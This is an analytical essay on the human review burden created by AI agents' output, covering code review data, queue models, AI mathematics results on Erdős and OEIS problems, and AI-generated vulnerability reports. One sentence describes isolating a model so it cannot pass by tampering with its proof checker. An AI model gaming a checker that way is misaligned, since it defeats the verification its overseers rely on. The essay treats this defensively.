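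This shows that agents often needed help with such tasks, but not how much time the help took. One intervention could be a single sentence or an afternoon of debugging. The figure leaves out failed tasks, which may have taken the most human time, and tasks whose outcome was unclear. It also doesn't count the time researchers spent reading work that needed no correction. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and if it mistakes failure for success more often on hard tasks, some of the "successful" hard tasks were failures.

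A later update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeed without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four human hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight. Agents also did better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

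A researcher doesn't know in advance which 35% of the longer tasks will succeed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. So someone still has to check the successful tasks, even though they needed no intervention.

The amount of work is also growing. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents failed to complete alone fell from 87% to 65% between March and October. If the number of tasks grew nearly as fast as the agents' working time, more tasks needed a person in October than in March, even though the agents had improved.

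*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic employees intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Better agents are a natural explanation, but people may also have learned to write clearer requests or stopped watching as closely. The average counts interventions rather than time spent, and it excludes review after the session ended.

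In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. In 35% of its stops, the agent was offering a choice between approaches, and in 13% it was clarifying a vague or incomplete request. Many of these stops probably reflect novelty in Liang's sense. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

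However, the agent may not have asked the right questions. An agent that confidently builds the wrong thing doesn't stop to ask, so a low number of questions could mean that the task was clear or that nobody noticed it was unclear.

Another Anthropic finding seems to show the opposite. Among customers who build their own agents on its models, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls (single actions such as running a command) on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may take on more of the complex tasks.

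A lower share can still mean more human work. If a simple task takes 10 tool calls and a complex one takes 200, then at those percentages people are involved in about 9 calls on the simple task and 134 on the complex one. Anthropic warns that its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 interactive sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. This fits Liang's view that specifying what one wants remains a human job. The study doesn't show that this job grows in proportion to the task, and it excluded agents that run without a person in the conversation.

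Expertise reduces the number of instructions an agent needs, but it can leave more to review after each one. In a typical expert session, one prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words in a novice session. At 240 words a minute, an expert would need about 13 minutes per prompt to read the output in full, though she may know which parts she can skip. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' and 4% of novices' still ended in verified success, which is a reason to give difficult work to someone who knows the subject.

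### What happened when output doubled

The best evidence on how review changes when a whole company produces more comes from He and colleagues, who followed 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Because the company also had more developers, total volume rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

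The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Combined with the growth in volume, these figures imply that the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, while the number with a written comment from a person rose by only about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did.

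The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. One would expect this if people had a fixed amount of time for close review and approved the rest without it. But automated reviewers' coverage rose from 19% of pull requests to 84%, and they may have found faults that people would otherwise have commented on.

The study doesn't show which of these explanations hold, because nobody recorded how many minutes people spent reviewing. A silent approval might follow half an hour of careful reading. Average review time rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI, but this figure comes from timestamps, so it includes time when the reviewer was doing something else. The study also doesn't show how difficulty affects review. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, but the data don't measure how novel each change was or how hard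 it was to check.

Other projects show a similar decline in comments. In the AI repositories that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers, comments on pull requests made with AI had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate by June 2026, and comments on pull requests without detectable AI use had fallen to 46%. The decline in both groups suggests that reviewers are short of time or less inclined to comment in general, rather than treating AI's work as a special case. Fleet operators' low review rate also predates their use of agents. In early 2024, people other than the author reviewed only about half of their pull requests.

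### When reviewers become the bottleneck

The company in He and colleagues' paper merged three times as many pull requests without building up a large backlog, partly because people reviewed a smaller share of them. A team that insists on proper review for every case will build up a backlog instead.

Suppose one reviewer handles six cases an hour on average. In the simplest queue model, cases arrive at random, review times vary randomly, and she takes cases in order. The average time from a case's arrival to her decision, in hours, is

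1 / (cases she can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour).

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 4.8 | 80% | 50 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 100 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 200 minutes |
| 6 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

Each figure includes ten minutes for the review itself. Going from 4.8 to 5.7 arrivals an hour adds only 19% to the workload but quadruples the delay. Cases sometimes arrive in clusters, and a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up, nor can she work ahead in quiet periods, because the later cases haven't arrived yet.

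A small increase in difficulty can have the same effect. If 4.8 cases still arrive each hour but the average review takes 12 minutes instead of 10, she can handle only five an hour, and the average delay rises from 50 minutes to five hours. Repeat reviews also add to her load. If she sends back a fifth of the cases she reviews, including repeats, and they return to her queue, 4.8 new cases an hour become six reviews an hour, and she can't keep up.

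The model is only a rough guide. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the delay at 5.7 arrivals would be 105 minutes instead of 200. The long delays take weeks to build up, and the formula doesn't apply to work that arrives in one batch. Forty changes that finish overnight will take her 6 hours and 40 minutes to review, even if nothing else arrives that day.

Adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the delay at 5.7 arrivals an hour from 200 minutes to 13. If arrivals also double, the delay is still only 103 minutes, because either reviewer can take the next case when the other is busy with a long one. This assumes that both can review every kind of case. Larger teams also have to spend time coordinating. In Liang's model, the team size that finishes one large project fastest falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with agents that multiply each person's output tenfold, partly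 because each person has more of the others' work to integrate.

If the team can't add reviewers or shorten reviews, it should slow the agents down. Once reviewers are the bottleneck, extra output only makes the queue longer, so the team can pause some agents and still approve as many changes, as long as reviewers always have a case to work on. Pausing them also avoids paying for work that goes out of date while it waits, and it stops other agents from building on outputs that nobody has approved.

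It is reasonable to slow the agents when reviewers have worked at more than about 80% of capacity for several days, including repeat reviews. The exact threshold is a judgment call, and urgent work needs a lower one. Queue length alone isn't enough to go by, because tired or hurried reviewers can keep the queue short by approving cases they haven't properly read. The team should also slow the agents if reviews become faster without the work becoming easier, or if people catch fewer planted errors when the queue is long.

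A simple way to do this is to limit the number of unreviewed cases, including tasks still in progress. If the limit is eight and has been reached, no agent starts another task that needs review until someone clears one. At six reviews an hour, the last of eight finished cases gets a decision after about 80 minutes on average. In the meantime, agents can do work that takes no reviewer time, such as checking their own changes for errors before submitting them.

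Companies may not want to slow down even when they should. Catalini and colleagues argue that a company can profit from releasing unverified work because it gets the benefits while others bear some of the risk. They recommend liability rules that make companies pay for the harm. Within a company, a manager whose target is the number of merged changes has a similar incentive, because an unread change counts as much as a carefully reviewed one.

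The team should usually slow the work that produces the least value per minute of review, even if other work takes longer to check. In the earlier example, a reviewer with five hours a day could find about 58 good easy outputs or 4 good hard ones. If a good hard output is worth less than fourteen easy ones, the team should hold back the hard tasks first. If it is worth more, perhaps because it fixes a fault that stops customers from paying, the team should hold back the easy tasks, such as library upgrades.

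## Two complete cases: open mathematics problems and software vulnerabilities

Proposed solutions to open mathematics problems are hard to review because there is no answer key and only a few specialists may be able to judge a proof. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked as open in an online database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes what happened to the answers at each stage of review.

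### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical prose. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws and a reviser tries to fix them. These steps repeat until the verifier approves the solution or the attempts run out. Feng, Trinh and colleagues explain in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) that the model finds flaws it missed while writing if a separate step checks the finished solution without the reasoning that led to it.

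The verifier approved answers to 212 of the 700 problems. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, reviewed these answers quickly and kept 27, accepting that fast judgments would be less reliable. Specialists on the team then examined the 27 closely and consulted outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new.

The team could not clearly mark 12 of the 212 answers right or wrong, in some cases because the question was open-ended. The table shows the pass precision for the other 200, which depends on what counts as a good answer.

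| Standard | Answers that meet it | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Also answers the question Erdős intended | 13 | 6.5% |
| Also appears to be new | 4 | 2% |
| Also has more than negligible novelty | 1 | 0.5% |

The 137 answers that fail the lowest standard had fundamental flaws. Another 50 were valid but answered a question Erdős didn't mean to ask, often a trivial one. Only 27 answers survived the quick review, so it must have removed at least 36 of the 63 technically correct answers. Presumably most of those removed were among these 50.

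Aletheia looked far more reliable on problems with known answers. According to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, 96% of the solutions it returned to a set of olympiad-style problems were correct, as were over 82% of those it returned to PhD-level exercises. The Erdős run used an earlier underlying model, so the comparison isn't exact. But one would also expect a drop, here to 31.5%, when a similar verifier checks a queue with far fewer good answers.

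The verifier's false accept rate was at least 22%, counting any technically correct answer as good. It approved 137 of 625 bad answers, assuming every answer it did not approve was bad. If some of those were good, the rate was higher because there were fewer bad answers in total. This rate is per problem, after all of Aletheia's revisions, so the rate for a single attempt could be lower.

People also disagreed about what counts as correct. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051, the only one of the four new results that the company rates above negligible novelty. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought an important step, which the agent had justified by citing "standard" theorems, was not rigorous enough. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper presents an answer from another run.

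### Why the literature took longest

The longest and hardest work was checking whether the correct solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question. A reader can stop checking a proof after following every step, but a search for an earlier solution has no clear stopping point, because failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

Earlier solutions can also be hard to recognise because nobody thought them important enough to advertise. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though the paper's authors apparently didn't notice that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 test used to select China's olympiad team.

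The number of apparently new solutions was once as high as nine. In the February 2026 version it is four, which Feng and colleagues call an upper limit. The count fell as the team searched further, again after outside experts saw the results, and again after publication. Every reduction came from questions about the literature rather than errors in the mathematics.

The other nine of the 13 good answers already had published solutions. In five cases Aletheia found the existing solution, and in four it worked out an answer that people later found in published work. The team read the agent's logs to check that it hadn't copied those four directly, but they couldn't tell from the logs whether it had absorbed a solution during training. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

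Working out what Erdős meant was slow for other reasons. A few problems had lost a condition when someone copied them into the database, and in problem 75 Erdős's own statement was flawed. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings and Aletheia used the wrong one because nobody had given it the database's definitions. Including them in the request would have taken little effort and saved expert time. The flawed statements would still have needed a mathematician who knew what made the question interesting.

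### The 488 problems that never reached a person

Nobody knows how many good answers the verifier rejected. It approved nothing for 488 problems, and if at least 3% of those had a good answer among the attempts, it rejected more good answers than the 13 it passed. Aletheia often outputs a statement that it can't solve the problem, so some of the 488 may have had no answers worth reading.

An audit sample would have narrowed this down. If mathematicians had read the last attempt at 100 of the 488 problems, chosen at random, and found no good answers, there could still have been about a dozen among the other 388. Reading those 100 rejected answers would have increased the team's existing 212 cases by almost half, so skipping the audit is understandable in a search for new results.

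The study also can't show that the verifier was good at recognising meaningful answers. If it missed no meaningful answers, it raised their share from 13 in 700 (1.9%) to 13 in 212 (6.1%). It helped mainly by removing 70% of the cases, and the team says the project would have been infeasible without that.

### What a formal proof settles

A proof checker is a much stricter filter than an AI verifier. The worker writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small trusted program checks that every step follows from the rules. However, Jiang, Liang and colleagues stress in *From Solvers to Research* (2026) that a proof can pass this check even if the formal statement doesn't capture the intended problem or the result isn't a new contribution.

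*OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. An earlier project had used AI to translate the conjectures into Lean, and a model had to prove or disprove each one. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, at an average cost of about $10 each. Only the text of the proof left the model's working area. Separate, clean systems then checked that it proved exactly the original statement and assumed nothing extra, so the model couldn't pass by tampering with the checker.

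This nearly eliminates false accepts on correctness, but leaves the statements themselves unchecked. When Adamczewski ran a second proof checker on the same submissions, it rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that the first checker had run out of resources to check fully, for a total of 144.

Nobody reviewed the 492 translations again for this study, and Adamczewski thinks at least some are probably wrong. People reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier system had resolved and found no mistranslations, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%, or about ten of the 147. The rate may also be higher among resolved conjectures than among all 492, because a mistranslated conjecture is often easier to settle.

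The review can then cost more than the proof. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes to compare a statement with the original (both figures are invented), the review costs $25, two and a half times as much as the average proof. Conjectures about integer sequences are also relatively easy to check, because they usually involve only whole numbers and elementary operations.

The checker also can't measure whether a conjecture matters. For 47% of these conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, which suggests few people had tried to solve them.

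Solved problems are also hard to count when a question has several readings. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the earlier system solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (*FRONTIERMATH ERDŐS*, 2026) note that the nine were formal statements covering seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. One of the others asks about "density", a word with several technical meanings. The system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the problem remains open under a third meaning.

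Adamczewski and Bloom moved most of the human judgment ahead of the models' work. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, chose 68 open conjectures whose solutions would deserve a paper in a leading journal. He also reviewed every statement the team had automatically translated into Lean. GPT-6 Astra then resolved two of the 68 within a limit of $300 per attempt, and four other models resolved none.

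After such a selection, a proof that passes the checker is known to be correct and is very likely to matter, but people still have to understand it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe their explanations of the proofs as placeholders until experts write full papers. They also warn that it can take time to see whether a solution contains a significant new idea or repackages old ones.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

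On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions. But according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative told the news site Retraction Watch that about half of the results had not been fully verified.

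A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that isn't an error rate, because it covers only problems found almost immediately.

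Closer checking of a few manuscripts found many more mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, an AI checker that Liu's group helped to build. One agent proposes possible errors in a proof, and another decides whether each is real. OSVerify found at least one nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The papers' main conclusions still held after revision. These papers were chosen for their prominence, so they are weak evidence about the other manuscripts, but they show that a paper can reach a correct conclusion and still need substantial checking.

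AI checkers like this can take over part of the work. On a test set of research-level proofs, OSVerify caught 58% of the invalid ones while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. Sixteen votes from the same model, without the division into two agents, caught 36%. Liu's group chose weak models, so stronger ones may do better. But OSVerify still accepted 42% of the invalid proofs, which is too many for it to replace a referee.

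Formal verification also failed to settle the dispute over an earlier OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, but critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the one in ordinary language. Liu notes that the proof concerned fluids with an added force, so it didn't solve the famous prize problem.

First Proof, a test in which mathematicians set research problems for AI, offers a comparison for the amount of work review takes. In its second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would require about 1,400 to 2,200 referee reports. OpenAI spent an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time on each result.

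OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the group confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group called publication the start of a process, because people need time to understand the work. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences to help with this.

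DeepMind, by contrast, did most of its checking before publishing, and waited long enough that other people independently solved some of the same problems. Publishing early lets other mathematicians use good results sooner, but leaves them to find the bad ones.

### Reports of software vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. Anyone can send a program's maintainers a false report of one, and the maintainers can't safely ignore any report, because a real flaw puts everyone who uses the program at risk. A language model can write a plausible report in minutes, but the maintainers may need hours to show that it is wrong.

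Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of the security reports received that year had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the security team typically spent between half an hour and three hours each on a report. Even at the low end, that is 1.5 hours of work per report, or 30 hours for each genuine vulnerability.

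Stenberg classed about a fifth of the reports as AI "slop". Removing all of these would have left 80 of every 100 reports, of which 5, or about 6%, would be genuine. Most of the false reports were not obvious slop, so a filter that only recognised AI-written text would have left most of the review work to be done. It could also have blocked reports of real flaws that someone found with AI.

curl paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities, so a sender had something to gain and almost nothing to lose. Suppose a report costs $1 to produce and has a 5% chance of earning $1,000. Sending it is worth $50 on average to the sender, even though it will probably waste the team's time. If the sender also had to leave a deposit and lost it when the report was false, a deposit above about $52 would make the report unprofitable. Someone with a 50% chance of being right would still expect to gain more than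 $470. These numbers are invented, and a deposit would also discourage honest beginners and people who can't afford to lose it.

curl chose to stop paying rewards at the end of January 2026. By April, Stenberg reported that the slop had largely stopped, but that better reports were now arriving faster than before. AI tools had improved in the meantime, so it's unclear how much of the change came from ending the rewards. The team's workload remained a problem, because a genuine report takes time to confirm and fix.

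Anthropic pays for the first human review of flaws that its own models find. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes how the company sends the most serious findings to professional reviewers before telling maintainers. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model on 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level on 98%. These figures measure agreement about severity, and if the reviewers saw the model's rating first, it may have influenced theirs.

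A later Anthropic report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), gives figures closer to pass precision. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated as high or critical severity. About 91% were real vulnerabilities, but only about 62% deserved either rating. A maintainer who prioritized fixes by the model's ratings would often interrupt other work for a less serious flaw.

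The maintainers may apply a stricter standard. A report from the same model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. With one accepted out of five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 62%. Other AI tools had already examined curl's code, so fewer flaws were probably left to find, which lowers the share of reports that are genuine.

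A repeatable test can do for a vulnerability report some of what Lean does for a proof. The sender supplies a test that shows the faulty behaviour, and an automated system runs it on an isolated copy of the program. If the test doesn't show the behaviour, the report goes back to the sender before a person reads it. If it does, the maintainers still have to decide whether the behaviour is a security flaw or works as documented, whether someone has already reported it, and how urgent it is. Mathematicians faced much the same questions about the Erdős solutions when they had to decide whether the agent had solved the right problem, whether the result was new and whether it mattered.

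### Who pays for review

The Erdős study and curl's inbox had similarly low shares of good cases, but they differed in the consequences of a mistake and in who bore the burden of review.

| | Erdős answers | Reports sent to curl in 2025 | Serious findings reviewed for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that were good | 6.5% | About 5% | About 91% real; about 62% also as serious as claimed |
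| Cost if the filter accepts a bad case | Experts' time, or a false claim of a new result | Maintainers' time, or a needless change to the code | Reviewers' time; maintainers' time if the reviewers also miss it |
| Cost if the filter rejects a good case | A problem stays open for longer | Users remain exposed to a real flaw | Users remain exposed to a real flaw |
| Who reviews first | DeepMind's mathematicians | curl's security team | Reviewers paid by Anthropic |

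DeepMind could use a strict filter because losing a solution to an old problem does little immediate harm. A filter for vulnerability reports has to be more lenient, at least for flaws that could be serious, so more false reports will reach people. This makes it especially important in security that whoever runs the agent pays for the first careful review. Otherwise the sender benefits from sending everything. Paying for the review gives the sender a reason to improve the agent or send fewer reports.

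The sender's review still can't replace the recipient's. A reviewer hired by an AI company may not know which behaviour curl's developers intended, just as most of DeepMind's first reviewers weren't specialists in the problems they read. Even if every report is correct, maintainers have limited time to repair the flaws, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures for this reason. A laboratory with a thousand confirmed findings should agree with each project's maintainers on how many they can handle and send the most serious ones first, although the rest will then stay unrepaired for longer.
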